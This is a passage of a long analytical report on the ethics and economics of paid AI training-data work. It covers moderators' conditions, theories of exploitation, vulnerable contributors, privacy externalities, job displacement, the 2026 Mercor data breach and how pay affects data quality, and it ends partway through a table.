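Both groups also work under close supervision, although the methods differ. Just over half of the African respondents worked only on site, where managers could watch them. One moderator described nine-hour days with five-minute breaks, and a team manager had to enforce a quota of 50 tasks a day. Software does much of the monitoring of professionals who work at home.

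Workers at every pay level are bound by confidentiality agreements. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026), which analyses employment contracts obtained under European data-protection law, argues that these agreements can help client companies avoid responsibility for how subcontractors treat people. Keeping quiet about the work may also harm moderators. In Gauthier and colleagues' international sample, those who had discussed their job with fewer people had worse symptoms of PTSD and depression. This may be because distress makes people withdraw, but a contract that discourages them from talking is unlikely to help.

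Exposure to violent or sexual material depends more on the task than on the pay. A lawyer who writes rubrics about supply contracts will rarely see any. Red teaming, for which the median advertised rate in the United States is $90 an hour, can expose workers to a great deal of it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) points out that red-teamers have to think up ways to make a model produce harmful content, document the result and start again, whereas moderators review what others have made.

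Pay is the clearest difference. Among the African respondents who answered the question, 72% earned $500 a month or less, so they had little to save for a gap between contracts. About 44% had contracts for more than eight hours a day, but 61% worked that long. Mercor's professionals more often complain of too few hours, though some work late into the night when tasks arrive.

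## When is paid data work exploitative, and who is most at risk?

Data work can be a fair bargain even when it is badly paid or unpleasant, and good pay doesn't guarantee that it is fair. Critics, however, often call the work exploitative because the pay is low or the material is disturbing. *AI's Dark Secrets* (Cairo Review, 2026), for example, is an essay on the "global exploitation" of data workers. A vendor that cheats people out of promised wages is plainly in the wrong, but a deal that everyone involved prefers to no deal is harder to judge.

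Suppose a contributor's next best option pays $2 an hour. A buyer offers her $4 an hour for annotation worth $30 an hour to the buyer, and she accepts. Nobody has lied to her or threatened her, and she is earning twice what she would have otherwise. Has the buyer exploited her?

### Dividing the gains

The deal creates a gain of $28 an hour, the difference between the $30 and the $2. She gets $2 of that gain and the buyer gets $26, or 93%. If fairness required an equal split, she would be paid $16 an hour.

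The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone. It also explains why few philosophers test for exploitation by asking whether both sides gain equally. A hiker lost in the desert might pay $1,000 for a bottle of water. The seller clearly seems to be exploiting the hiker, but if the hiker values staying alive at $1 million, the hiker gets 99.9% of the gain. The equal-gain test would therefore make the hiker the exploiter.

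The philosopher Alan Wertheimer proposed a different standard, under which a fair price is what people would pay in a competitive market where both sides are well informed and neither is under undue pressure. The hiker's $1,000 is unfair by this standard because water costs far less wherever several people sell it.

In the annotation example, the answer depends on what the contributor would earn in a competitive market, which the example doesn't specify. If several buyers competed for her and she knew what each was offering, her pay might settle at $9 an hour, in which case the buyer would be underpaying her by $5. But if thousands of equally able people would gladly do the work for $3, competition might not lift the rate above $4, and the buyer would pass Wertheimer's test while keeping $26 an hour.

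Nobody can observe this hypothetical price. Buyers' power over wages suggests that many real rates fall below it, but doesn't show whether any particular rate does.

Kuyumcuoğlu, in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge*, points out that Wertheimer ignores how well off the two sides are apart from the deal. The philosopher Ruth Sample finds Wertheimer's standard too conservative, and John Locke's older version shows why. Locke thought a merchant could charge more for corn in a port close to famine than in a prosperous one, because each port had its own market price, but couldn't charge a captain in distress £5,000 for a £100 anchor. By this reasoning, a vendor may pay the going rate in Cairo, however low, but may not pay one woman less than her neighbours because she has a sick child.

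Sample and Jeremy Snyder ask instead whether the deal meets the weaker party's basic needs. At forty hours a week, $4 an hour might meet them in some cities. If the platform offers only five hours of work a week, $4 an hour won't be enough, and even $16 might not be. The needs test therefore takes account of a shortage of tasks, which the hourly rate alone leaves out. But it is a poor definition of a fair exchange, because two people can be equally poor without either exploiting the other.

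### Power and respect

Nicholas Vrousalis thinks exploitation is wrong because it involves domination, not because of how much someone is paid. In his account, exploiters enrich themselves by using their power over people to get them to act. If a data contributor works an extra unpaid hour each day because the buyer can close her account without giving a reason, Vrousalis could call this exploitation whether she earns $4 or $16.

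Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan who works from Colombia labeling data for Appen, an Australian data vendor, agreed to be named in MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022). The magazine left out the name of one of Appen's clients because a spokesperson said the company could punish Fuentes if it appeared. Fuentes had little bargaining power because her income depended on the account.

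Richard Arneson objects that power over someone isn't wrong in itself. A sandwich seller has some power over a hungry customer but does nothing wrong by charging the normal price. This is a good objection to treating every inequality as exploitation, but it has less force when a platform can dismiss people without explanation or appeal, because that is arguably an unfair term of the deal, just as a low rate can be.

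Other philosophers see exploitation as a failure of respect. Sample thinks it is disrespectful to profit from an injustice that someone has suffered. If the contributor's alternative pays only $2 because a government has barred her from better jobs, the buyer gains from that ban. Matt Zwolinski replies that a builder who charges the normal price to rebuild a house after arson also gains from an injustice, but hasn't exploited the owner. On his view, we still have to ask whether the terms are fair.

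When a lab hires contributors through a vendor, it is harder to say who is to blame. A lab might pay the vendor $12 for an hour of work, of which the contributor gets $4. Benjamin Ferguson argues that exploiters must gain unfairly and must believe, or ought to believe, that their gains wrong the other person. A lab that never asks what its vendor pays contributors could still meet the second condition, since it ought to have asked.

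### Can a voluntary deal be worse than no deal?

The buyer in the example had no duty to hire anyone. If it had ignored the contributor, she would be earning $2, and few people would have blamed the buyer. Hiring her at $4 left her better off, so it is hard to explain how that could be worse than ignoring her.

Philosophers call this argument the non-worseness claim. It applies only to voluntary deals that benefit both sides and harm nobody else, so it may not cover a contributor who sells a video with her relatives in it. Most exploitation theorists doubt the claim, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone who accepts it could still think that paying her $4 is wrong. If ignoring her is no better, then perhaps rich companies also do wrong when they offer poor people nothing.

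The claim's weakness is that it compares $4 only with $2. If the buyer could pay $9 and still gain $21 an hour, there was a third option that was better for her. A buyer who is free to walk away from a deal isn't obviously free to set any terms. But the claim is a serious argument against banning such work, because a ban could leave her with the $2.

### What makes a contributor vulnerable

The woman in the example is vulnerable because her alternatives are poor. If she could find other work at $8 an hour, she could turn the buyer down.

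Weak legal status also puts workers at risk. An undocumented migrant may have the skills for a better job but no permission to take it, and someone who works under someone else's name can't easily complain about missing pay.

Other contributors can't judge the risks. Some tasks ask for selfies or pictures of friends and family, and the Social Science Research Council reports that workers don't learn what systems the images will train or how this could affect their privacy. When Kenyan labellers accused Appen of modern slavery, the company replied that it requires informed consent for image projects but can't name its clients. Informed consent is difficult when people don't know which company will use their photos. Appen gave no further details when asked how people consent, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

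Finally, the content can harm workers even when the terms of the work are good. Rojas, in *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, describes people sorting thousands of crime-scene images to train a model to write autopsy reports.

These problems often occur together but need different remedies. Better pay makes up for poor alternatives, but it doesn't give anyone a work permit, explain a licence or make a photograph less disturbing.

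### Venezuela

Venezuela has the best-documented case of a data-labelling boom in a collapsing economy. Carmakers began to spend heavily on labelled video for self-driving cars around 2017, when hyperinflation was wiping out Venezuelan salaries. Florian Alexander Schmidt, who studies the industry, estimated that 200,000 Venezuelans had registered with two platforms, Hive Micro and Spare5, by mid-2018. They made up 75% of the workforce on each. (As with Mercor's network of five million, registrations overstate the number of people working.)

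Fuentes trained as an oil and gas engineer and joined Appen as a student. After she moved to Colombia and fell seriously ill with diabetes, Appen paid her about as much as her call-centre job and let her rest at home. She averaged $70 a week until more people joined and tasks became scarce. By 2022 she earned $6 to $8 in some weeks, less than the $10 minimum for withdrawals, and occasionally $300 in a few hours. She stayed near her computer because a good task could disappear within seconds.

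Scale AI, which recruited in Venezuela through its platform Remotasks, invited people there in 2020 to join a new programme with minimum hourly wages and bonuses. A few months later it stopped paying for work beyond 60 hours a week. It cut the bonuses in early 2021 and closed the programme that April. Many workers said they never received their final payment, while Scale said its records showed no outstanding payments.

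In a study cited by Global Labour University (2024), Venezuelans said they did this work mainly to survive the crisis. They also wanted protection from the falling value of the bolívar and, during the pandemic, to avoid infection. A person with those motives will accept very poor terms, but would also lose a great deal if the platform left. Neither the study nor Schmidt's estimate shows how many families came to depend on this income, or what they earned per hour once unpaid time is counted.

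### Refugees and borrowed accounts

There is much less evidence on refugees. Privacy International's summary of a Wired article, *Hidden industry of low-paid workers fuels "AI"*, lists refugee camps in Kenya and Lebanon among the hot spots for labelling, but doesn't give the number of workers or their pay. Refugees' legal position probably matters as much as their poverty. Fuentes had Colombian citizenship through her family and could work in a call centre, while her husband struggled to get permission to work.

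The platforms' own rules can put people in a similar position. Outlier sets pay by country, so the same work earns far more in Europe than in much of Africa or Asia. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found a black market in European accounts. Buyers can earn the higher rate, but they risk losing the account and its earnings, and they can't appeal without revealing who they are.

Some companies seek out displaced people and treat them better. Ingrid Hernández, a former teacher from Venezuela, joined the data company DignifAI as a labeller in late 2022 and was supervising a project by February 2023, according to Global Voices' *Latin America* (2024). DignifAI offers psychological support and training in subjects such as digital marketing. This account comes from the company's own employees and doesn't show how typical her promotion was.

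### Minors using adult accounts

Platforms require contributors to be at least 18, but WIRED found in November 2023 that teenagers were getting around this with relatives' documents. Its reporter spoke to four people in Pakistan and Kenya who had joined as minors. One of them, a Pakistani it calls Hassan, started on the platform Toloka at 15. Hassan polled a chat group of almost 10,000 people who worked on a Microsoft data platform. Of the 96 who replied, about a fifth said they were under 18.

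The poll suggests that Hassan's case wasn't a rare exception, but it can't show how common underage work is. Fewer than 1% of the group replied, nobody checked respondents' ages, and teenagers may have been more willing than adults to answer another young worker. Julian Posada, a researcher at Yale, also met a Venezuelan family of six who said they shared one account, with children as young as 13 taking over when the adults' backs hurt.

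Hassan first earned $1 to $2 an hour, which by his account was several times Pakistan's minimum wage. Under the non-worseness claim, that pay would count strongly in the platform's favour. But while he was a minor, he had to classify descriptions of rape and sexualised images of children, and he says it still affects him. A 15-year-old can't be expected to foresee that, so his agreement carries little weight, whatever the pay.

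The rate didn't last either. By the time of the interview, Hassan was 18 and made $100 a month working 14 hours a day. If he worked 22 days a month, he earned about 32 cents an hour.

Children also contribute data through their parents. One task on the platform Clickworker offered parents €2 for five photographs of their baby. A parent can consent on the baby's behalf but can't know how the pictures will be used in twenty years.

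### Prisoners

In 2019 a Finnish start-up, Vainu, had inmates at two prisons label text. This small project doesn't show how many prisoners elsewhere do similar work or whether large labs use the results.

Wertheimer's market test is hard to apply in a prison, because inmates can't look for another buyer for their labour. Domination is the more obvious concern, especially if inmates who refuse a task could lose privileges or have the refusal held against them at a parole hearing. Labelling might still be more pleasant than the other prison jobs available. Judging a particular scheme would require knowing the pay, the alternatives and what happens to inmates who refuse.

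### Laid-off professionals

People in richer countries can also lack good alternatives to data work. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off corporate staff, underemployed writers and new graduates with advanced degrees. It is a journalistic account, so it can't show what share of contributors had lost a job.

In the American survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 22% of respondents said they had at some time been homeless because they couldn't afford housing. One worker on Google projects said of the companies, "they know the job market sucks, so what are you gonna do?"

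Wertheimer measures exploitation against the price a competitive market would set, so a well-paid worker can lose more dollars an hour to it than a poorly paid one. A laid-off designer who takes $40 an hour for work that would fetch $70 in such a market loses $30, while an annotator who gets $4 instead of $9 loses $5. But the annotator's case is more urgent, because she may be unable to pay for food without that $5, and the designer may find a job next year and leave.

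### People who draw on abuse or illness

There is no confirmed market in accounts of illness or trauma, and the closest well-described case is non-commercial. In *Can Data Work be Reparative?*, Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor (2026) studied Tattle, an Indian organisation that builds datasets to detect online abuse. They interviewed 12 contributors and staff, and one of the researchers worked alongside the team from April to December 2024.

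For one dataset, Tattle paid 23 people to write Hindi prompts that test how chatbots handle hate and sexual violence. All had experienced such harms or worked closely with victims. Tattle paid them 1,200 rupees ($13.50) an hour, around ten times the industry rate in India, and shared out leftover money at the end, which raised the pay to about $20 an hour. It held six 90-minute workshops, no more than one a week, and opened the documents only during them. Contributors could talk to a counsellor trained to work with trauma.

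Most of those interviewed were satisfied and said the project's purpose mattered more to them than the money. One of them, an assistant professor, acknowledged that others might need the payment more. An earlier contributor had turned the project down because the pay was too low. Twelve interviews at one organisation can't show how people would fare with an ordinary vendor, and the team that conducted them included a collaborator. These contributors also used their experience to write prompts, which may be less exposing than selling the story of one's own assault.

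### What would exclusion cost?

Many contributors have good reasons to want this work. In the American survey, 34% of respondents reported a disability. One had caught COVID three times in an on-campus job, with worse lasting symptoms each time, and moved to online work to avoid another infection. The Pulitzer Center reports that Lílian, in Brazil, left a formal job to look after her daughter and spent a month trying to pass Appen's tests. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* reports that European data workers, too, are often highly educated people seeking flexibility, though their conditions are usually poor.

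Even some underage workers were content. A Pakistani worker who started at 17, when most of his friends were waiting tables, told WIRED that he loved the work. He made up to $100 a month working three or four hours a day after school, and being paid in dollars protected him from the weak local currency.

If platforms shut such people out to protect them, they may go somewhere worse. After Uber bought the owner of Spare5 in 2019 and restricted access to the platform, many of its labellers moved to Remotasks. Excluding a whole country would also make borrowed accounts more valuable.

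A wage floor is less drastic than a ban, but it carries a similar risk that the contributor loses the work. In the $4 example, suppose a law set the minimum at $9. She would gain $5 an hour if the buyer kept her on and lose $2 if it moved the work elsewhere, so she would gain on average if her chance of keeping the work was above about 29%. Her chance might well be higher than that, because a buyer that gains $26 an hour when it pays $4 would still gain $21 when it pays $9. It would be much lower if the work were worth only $5 an hour to the buyer, or if a contributor in the next country would do it for $4.

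The case for excluding minors from violent and sexual material is much stronger, since no wage makes it suitable for them. But a better age check wouldn't relieve the poverty that led Hassan to use a relative's name. Allen Wood, another philosopher of exploitation, suggests giving vulnerable people resources so that they don't need the bad offer. This would protect the child and help the family, but somebody has to pay for it, and platforms have shown little sign of being willing to.

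### Can pay be too high?

Research ethicists have dealt with a related worry for decades. Committees that review medical studies try to prevent "undue inducement", an offer so attractive that people ignore the risks. Abadie, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Pursuing Fair and Just Compensation for Research Participants*, complain that the committees have little guidance on what counts as "undue", so many default to very small payments. Largent, Emanuel and Fernandez Lynch, in *Filthy Lucre or Fitting Offer?*, find the suspicion of payment odd, because in most of life, failing to pay for something that wasn't a gift is called theft.

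According to slides on the US NIH website, based on work by Wertheimer and three colleagues, payment never coerces, because an offer isn't a threat, and it undermines consent only when it distorts how people see the risks and benefits. It's reasonable for a student to join a safe study purely for the money, but not to stop reading at the fee and miss a warning about liver damage.

Most annotation passes this test easily. If the buyer in the example raises its offer for labelling photographs of furniture from $4 to $20, the contributor has no serious danger to overlook, and the raise gives her more of the gain. The worry is more plausible for someone who sells an irrevocable licence to her voice or signs up to read accounts of child abuse, because a large payment today could distract her from harm she will notice only years later.

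Even there, a low rate is a poor safeguard. If the buyer cuts the pay for sorting crime-scene images from $20 to $4, people with better options will leave, and those who remain will be the ones least able to refuse the work or to stop when it begins to affect them. Tattle instead combined high pay with short sessions and counselling. The buyer of a recording could explain the licence in plain words, check that the seller has understood it and give her a few days to change her mind, without reducing the fee.

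## What costs come after the sale, and who else bears them?

A few days to reconsider would help a woman who sells a recording, but not the sister whose illness she mentions in it, because nobody asked the sister for permission. A data externality is an effect of one person's data on someone who took no part in the sale. It can fall on a seller's relatives, colleagues or former employer, and it can also lower the price other people get for their own data.

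### How one sale lowers the price of the next

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) offers a possible reason why people hand over personal data for little or nothing even if they value their privacy. Other people's data may already have revealed much of what a person would like to hide, so she has less left to protect. The paper uses a mathematical model of a company that buys data to predict something about each person.

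Suppose two sisters, Nora and Ella, have risks of a certain illness with a correlation of 0.8. A company wants to estimate both risks, and each sister would let it learn her exact risk for $100. Nora sells first. The square of the correlation, 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, is the share of the variance in Ella's risk that Nora's data explains, so the company's average squared error in estimating Ella's risk falls by 64%.

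Ella has now lost $64 worth of privacy and received nothing. If she sells too, she gives up only the remaining 36%, so she will accept $36. She values her privacy as much as Nora does, but her price is much lower.

The company can save more by making both offers at once. If each sister expects the other to accept $36, each will accept it herself. The company then pays $72 for both sisters' data, less than it would have paid for Nora's alone. Each sister has given up $100 worth of privacy for $36.

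Whether the deal is wasteful as well as unfair depends on what the data is worth to the company. If it is worth $150 per sister, the company's $300 outweighs the $200 of lost privacy, and the deal is unfair only in how it divides the gain. If it is worth $80 per sister, the company still makes a profit of $88, but the sisters lose $128 between them, so the company and the two sisters together are $40 worse off than if nobody had sold.

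The 64% figure assumes that Nora's data reveals her risk exactly. In the formal model the data is noisy. If the noise varies as much as the trait itself, the price is:

price = v × (1 − L)² / (2 − L)

Here *v* is the value a person puts on complete privacy, and *L* is the share of the variance in her trait that other people's data already explains. If Ella is the only seller, *L* is 0 and she gets $50. If Nora also sells, *L* is 0.32 and Ella gets about $27.50, a drop of 45% rather than 64%. Data from both sisters now costs slightly more than data from one ($55 against $50), and would cost less only if their correlation were above about 0.85.

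Other assumptions favour the company, which makes take-it-or-leave-it offers and gets the outcome it prefers when several are possible. If each sister expected the other to refuse $36, both would refuse, because a sister who sold alone would give up the full $100. The model also assumes that people know how much others have revealed about them. Few people who sell phone calls could work that out, so low prices for recordings probably have more to do with weak bargaining power and vague licences. People may also mind telling a company something even if it could already have guessed it.

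The effect also depends on how closely people resemble each other. At a correlation of 0.1, one person's data explains only 1% of the variance in another person's trait, but small correlations add up when many people sell. Acemoglu and colleagues consider two groups of ten people. Members of the first group value their privacy slightly less than the buyer values the information, so they always sell. If members of the second group value their privacy three times as much as the buyer values the information, a correlation of 0.12 between the groups is enough, by the paper's formula, for the market to do more harm than good.

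Competition between buyers doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse. Other economists have argued that markets produce too little data sharing, since, for example, one patient's records might improve another's treatment. The model allows for such benefits, but they outweigh the harm only if the people whose information leaks don't mind too much.

Acemoglu and colleagues propose, as one remedy, an intermediary that removes whatever a person's data reveals about others before the buyer sees it. This could suit a company that wants to show Nora advertisements, but it would be of little use to a lab, which is usually paying for patterns that hold for many people rather than for information about Nora herself.

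### Training one's replacement

Experts in the same field share much of their knowledge. Other lawyers know most of what one lawyer knows about ending a supply contract, so a model that learns it from her can compete with all of them, and they could lose income.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab offers each of 1,000 lawyers $5,000 to contribute to a dataset. If they all accept, the resulting model will reduce each lawyer's future earnings by $20,000. Each contribution has an equal effect, so a lawyer's own contribution adds about $20 to her loss. The table shows her net gain or loss.

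| Her choice | If the other 999 refuse | If the other 999 sell |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | $0 | −$19,980 |
| Sell | +$4,980 | −$15,000 |

Whatever the others do, she is $4,980 better off if she sells. The same is true of every other lawyer, so they all sell, and each ends up $15,000 worse off than if they had all refused. Her sale costs the other 999 lawyers $20 each, or $19,980 in total, and the lab doesn't account for this loss in its $5,000 offer.

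If the lawyers could decide together, they would turn down anything below $20,000 each, which is the economic case for collective bargaining. Collective bargaining would be hard to achieve, because a profession is much larger than the group a lab needs. If there were 10,000 lawyers and the lab needed 1,000, the other 9,000 would lose $20,000 each and receive nothing. A lab could also recruit the people with least to lose. A retired lawyer has no future earnings at stake, and one who has just lost her job may have few. The privacy model has the same weakness, since the harm arises when people who don't mind selling resemble people who do mind.

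Early contributions probably also matter more than later ones. If the lab learns most of what it needs from the first hundred lawyers, a lawyer who refuses after that protects her colleagues even less.

Lost earnings, unlike lost privacy, can become other people's gains. If lawyers have to charge less because of a model, their clients keep the difference, and some people who could never afford a lawyer may get decent advice. These gains could match or exceed the lawyers' $20 million loss. The example shows only that every lawyer's willingness to accept $5,000 is no evidence that $5,000 makes up for the harm, not that the lab shouldn't build the dataset.

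### Does the data displace the people who supply it?

Vendors are fairly open about what the data is for. A Mercor listing described in InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) offered experienced financial advisers $90 to $150 an hour to help refine AI systems built to replicate real investment advice. The advisers would check how a model put together a portfolio, judged a client's attitude to risk and planned withdrawals in retirement. The Star describes Mercor's contractors as helping to make their own and their colleagues' jobs obsolete. These accounts are evidence of what the work is for, but they don't establish that anyone has lost a job because of it.

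Katya, the writer whose Mercor project ended within days, lost work to AI before she sold any data. She had moved from journalism into content marketing because it seemed more stable, and AI then automated much of the field. She told Dzieza that she had lost her job because of ChatGPT and was now being asked to train a model to do a terrible version of that job. Refusing would not have brought her job back. ChatGPT had learned from other people's writing, and she needed money for somewhere to live.

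Her case also shows why displacement is hard to measure. If contributors have worse careers than other people in their professions, that may be because losing work led them to sell data, not the reverse.

Meta's employees had even less choice. In April 2026 the company told its American staff that it would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take screenshots, because its models needed examples of how people use computers. According to Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Verge, when an employee asked about opting out, the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied that there was no such option on a work laptop. More than 1,800 people signed a petition. Meta also announced in April that it would cut about a tenth of its workforce, and did so in May.

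A month is hardly enough time to collect the data, train a model and hand over the work of thousands of people, so the recordings probably didn't replace the employees. Token Runner found contradictory accounts of whether the recordings were used to train any model. The better-founded complaint is that staff had to supply data for agents that Bosworth hoped would "primarily do the work", and had no chance to refuse or name a price.

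There is good evidence, including Surge AI's customer-support experiment, that expert data can make models better at the tasks it covers. Contributors can also lose their data work when models improve, as the linguist did when she or her colleagues could no longer stump them. It is much less certain whether lawyers or financial advisers lose their ordinary work as a result. A researcher could compare professions in which labs have bought a lot of data with similar ones in which they have bought little, but labs keep their purchases secret. The researcher would also have to separate the effect of paid data from the effect of what models learn from the web.

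Many contributors would say that if they refused, someone else would take the job. In the example of the 1,000 lawyers they would be right, since a lawyer who refuses gives up $5,000 to prevent $20 of harm to herself and $19,980 of harm spread thinly over everyone else. In a larger profession with plenty of willing substitutes, her refusal would prevent almost no harm. This argument is a good defence of a contributor who needs the money, but a weaker defence of the lab, because the lab decides whether to buy the whole dataset. The lab can still reply that a rival would buy it instead.

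AI could instead increase demand for experts. In June 2026 Mercor (2026) wrote that "as AI gets more powerful, human expertise gets more valuable". Suppose a model reduces the time a lawyer spends on a contract from ten hours to four. Lawyers will have as much work as before if clients bring them two and a half times as many contracts. Some of these could come from the many small businesses that now sign contracts without legal advice. If demand grows more than that, the externality becomes a benefit shared by lawyers who never sold training data.

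But Mercor profits when people believe this, and its own growth is weak evidence for it. Labs may pay more lawyers to teach models while clients pay fewer lawyers for advice. Even if total demand for lawyers holds up, the extra work may go to senior people who can check a model's advice rather than to the juniors who used to draft it.

### Relatives, colleagues and former employers

Even if an app such as Neon records only one side of a call, that side can reveal a lot about the other person. If a woman asks her mother how the chemotherapy went, the recording reveals the mother's cancer without including her voice. The daughter earns 15 cents a minute, while her mother gets nothing and may never find out about the recording. Because of a security flaw in Neon, strangers could also have read the transcript.

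Removing names from such a recording only partly protects the mother, because anyone who recognises the daughter also learns about her mother. A contract like Claru AI's doesn't help much either, because the person being paid is the one who promises that everyone in the recording has consented.

The same problem affects companies. In January 2026, WIRED's *OpenAI Is Asking Contractors to Upload Work From Past Jobs* reported on records from OpenAI and the vendor Handshake AI, which were asking contractors for real assignments from their current or previous workplaces. OpenAI wanted to compare its models' performance with people's on the same tasks.

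According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, contractors had to submit the actual file, such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or code repository, rather than a description of the work. They also had to include the original request, such as a manager's instructions. The companies preferred complex work that had taken a long time. Contractors had to remove confidential and personal information themselves, with the help of an OpenAI tool called "Superstar Scrubbing".

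This is difficult for a contractor. Suppose a former consultant uploads a pricing model she built for a supermarket chain. She can delete the chain's name and its customers' details, but the formulas may be the confidential part, and without them the file would be useless to OpenAI. More complex work is more likely to contain something her old employer would want to protect. She may also have forgotten what her contract says, and a tool that looks for names can't determine whether a formula is a trade secret.

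Most employees don't own what they produce at work, so the consultant is probably selling something that belongs to someone else. The employer can sue her. TechCrunch's *OpenAI is reportedly asking contractors to upload real work from past jobs* (2026) cites an intellectual property lawyer who thinks OpenAI is also "putting itself at great risk". The supermarket and the colleagues who worked on the model have no say in the sale.

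WIRED describes the files as material for evaluating models, while Outlook Business also mentions training. If OpenAI uses them only as tests, the consultant's formulas are less likely to end up in a model's answers. But OpenAI still has to hold a copy, and it can learn from the results which tasks to train for next. A lab can avoid some of these problems by asking the company that owns the files for permission, as Mercor did when it advertised for founders who could authorise access to their own code.

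### The Mercor breach of March 2026

Contributors also have to trust a vendor with information about themselves. In March 2026 hackers attacked Mercor through LiteLLM, free software that thousands of companies use to connect their programs to AI services. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that a group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM to steal login credentials. LiteLLM's maintainers removed the code within hours of its discovery, but companies that had already installed it were exposed.

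According to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), the code gave an intruder access to some of the company's systems between March 24 and March 30. Mercor told its staff about the attack on March 31. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, then claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. It published samples that appeared to include Slack messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

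Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, a page from a law firm that represents people affected by data breaches, lists what the hackers allegedly took:

| Material | Amount |
|---|---|
| Candidates' records, including CVs, contact details and Social Security numbers | 211 gigabytes |
| Video and identity checks, including recorded interviews and government identity documents | about 3 terabytes |
| Source code and data from internal systems | 939 gigabytes |

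These amounts come from a legal complaint that relied on public reporting. They add up to slightly more than the four terabytes Lapsus$ claimed, so they may well have come from the hackers. Mercor has confirmed that the intruder downloaded personal information, but hasn't published a breakdown.

Mercor and the complaint in one class action also describe the number of people affected differently, but they could both be right. Mercor says that "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected. The complaint, filed on April 1, puts the number at more than 40,000 US residents, according to ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*. That is about 0.8% of five million.

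Some of those people may never have earned anything from Mercor. Katya had to turn on her camera and talk to an AI interviewer called Melvin weeks before she received an offer, and the stolen files allegedly include such interviews. The hackers could therefore have recordings of the faces and voices of applicants whom Mercor turned down, along with their identity documents.

Mercor emailed contributors about the incident in early April, but didn't tell individuals what the hackers had taken from them until June 25 and 26, about twelve weeks after the attack. It said the review had taken time because it needed to be accurate. It also offered 24 months of free credit monitoring, which alerts people when something changes in their credit file. That helps against someone who opens a bank account with a stolen Social Security number, but it doesn't detect a cloned voice, and people will still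 have the same face and voice after the 24 months end. Mercor said in June that it had no evidence of fraud involving the data.

The labs had reason to worry about their own secrets. OpenAI kept its projects with Mercor running while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data, and said its users' data wasn't affected. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic investigated too. Mercor later called the effect on customers' information "very limited", because many customers run projects on their own platforms.

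Meta suspended all its work with Mercor, and contributors lost income immediately. Those on Meta projects couldn't log hours unless the work resumed, according to WIRED's *Meta pauses work with Mercor after data breach* (2026), so they could effectively be out of a job. *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*, from teiss, reports that Meta ended the relationship after a security review. If that is right, the work never resumed. Mercor nevertheless announced in June that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it in recent months, which can be true only if it doesn't count Meta as one of them. In July, Dina reported that Mercor was in early talks with investors about a valuation of $20 billion, twice the figure from before the breach.

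Contractors began to sue within days. HR Dive found at least four proposed class actions in the federal court for Northern California in April. The plaintiffs accuse Mercor of negligence, breach of implied contract and breach of privacy, among other things. SC Media reports that they want compensation for what they spend dealing with identity theft, as well as court orders against the company.

Some of the claims go beyond the breach. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling*, the plaintiffs allege that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the data with clients, trained AI models on recorded job interviews, and shared background checks in violation of federal rules. They also allege that Mercor trained clients' models on material that may belong to other companies, a risk OpenAI also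 took with its contractors' old files. Mercor "strongly" disputes these claims and calls them speculative.

The breach also took up contributors' time. One plaintiff says she spent hours on some days researching what had happened and dealing with the consequences. This could greatly reduce the effective pay for a short project. Someone who worked 20 hours at $45 an hour and then spent another 20 protecting her identity would effectively earn $22.50 an hour, even if nobody ever misused her data.

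## How do pay and conditions affect the quality of the data?

Contributors lose time and money to low pay, short deadlines and data breaches. If these conditions also make the data worse, labs are harmed too and have a selfish reason to treat contributors better. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*, a commentary on an earlier investigation by The Verge, argues that the economics of cheap annotation encourage workers to cut corners or leave. Experiments support only part of this argument, which is attractive because it would mean that nobody has to choose between good data and decent work.

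### Four kinds of quality

A label is accurate if it is correct. Contributors agree if they give the same label, whether or not it is correct. An answer is original if it is the contributor's own and adds something that the model or other contributors hadn't already supplied. A dataset has good coverage if it contains the range of cases the model will have to handle, including rare ones.

Agreement between annotators is the easiest to measure because it requires no answer key, but it can rise while the data gets worse. People who label clothing in photographs may have to decide whether a suit of armour counts. If the vendor tells them all to leave armour out, they will agree, even if the lab wanted it included.

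Some disagreement among annotators comes from the texts themselves. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 Americans labelled texts from published studies and disagreed more about those that had also divided other human coders. People can also disagree because of their values, which isn't an error. A vendor that pays only for answers matching the majority would penalise people for noticing that a text is ambiguous.

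Coverage and originality can conflict too. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) surveyed 250 Americans about drones and privacy, and checked their answers for signs of chatbot use. The answers that seemed chatbot-written typically covered four themes, while the others covered one. But the chatbot answers were more alike, and only 11% of them included a request to delete the data, compared with 30% of the others. A lab that graded each answer separately might prefer the chatbot answers and end up with a poorer picture of what people want.

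### Does higher pay buy better work?

In 2009, Mason and Watts reported two experiments on Mechanical Turk in which higher pay led people to do more tasks but not to do them better. People who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so the extra money didn't motivate them to take more care.

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found that this depends on the task. They paid people on the same site 50 cents to find 20 spelling errors that the researchers had planted in an article. Some could earn another dollar if they found at least 75% of the errors that other workers found. They found 1.3 more errors on average than people who weren't offered a bonus. The researchers then tried a bonus on three other tasks:

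| Task | Did people who took longer do better? | Effect of a $1 bonus for good work |
|---|---|---|
| Finding spelling errors | Yes, by 0.42 errors a minute | 1.3 more errors found |
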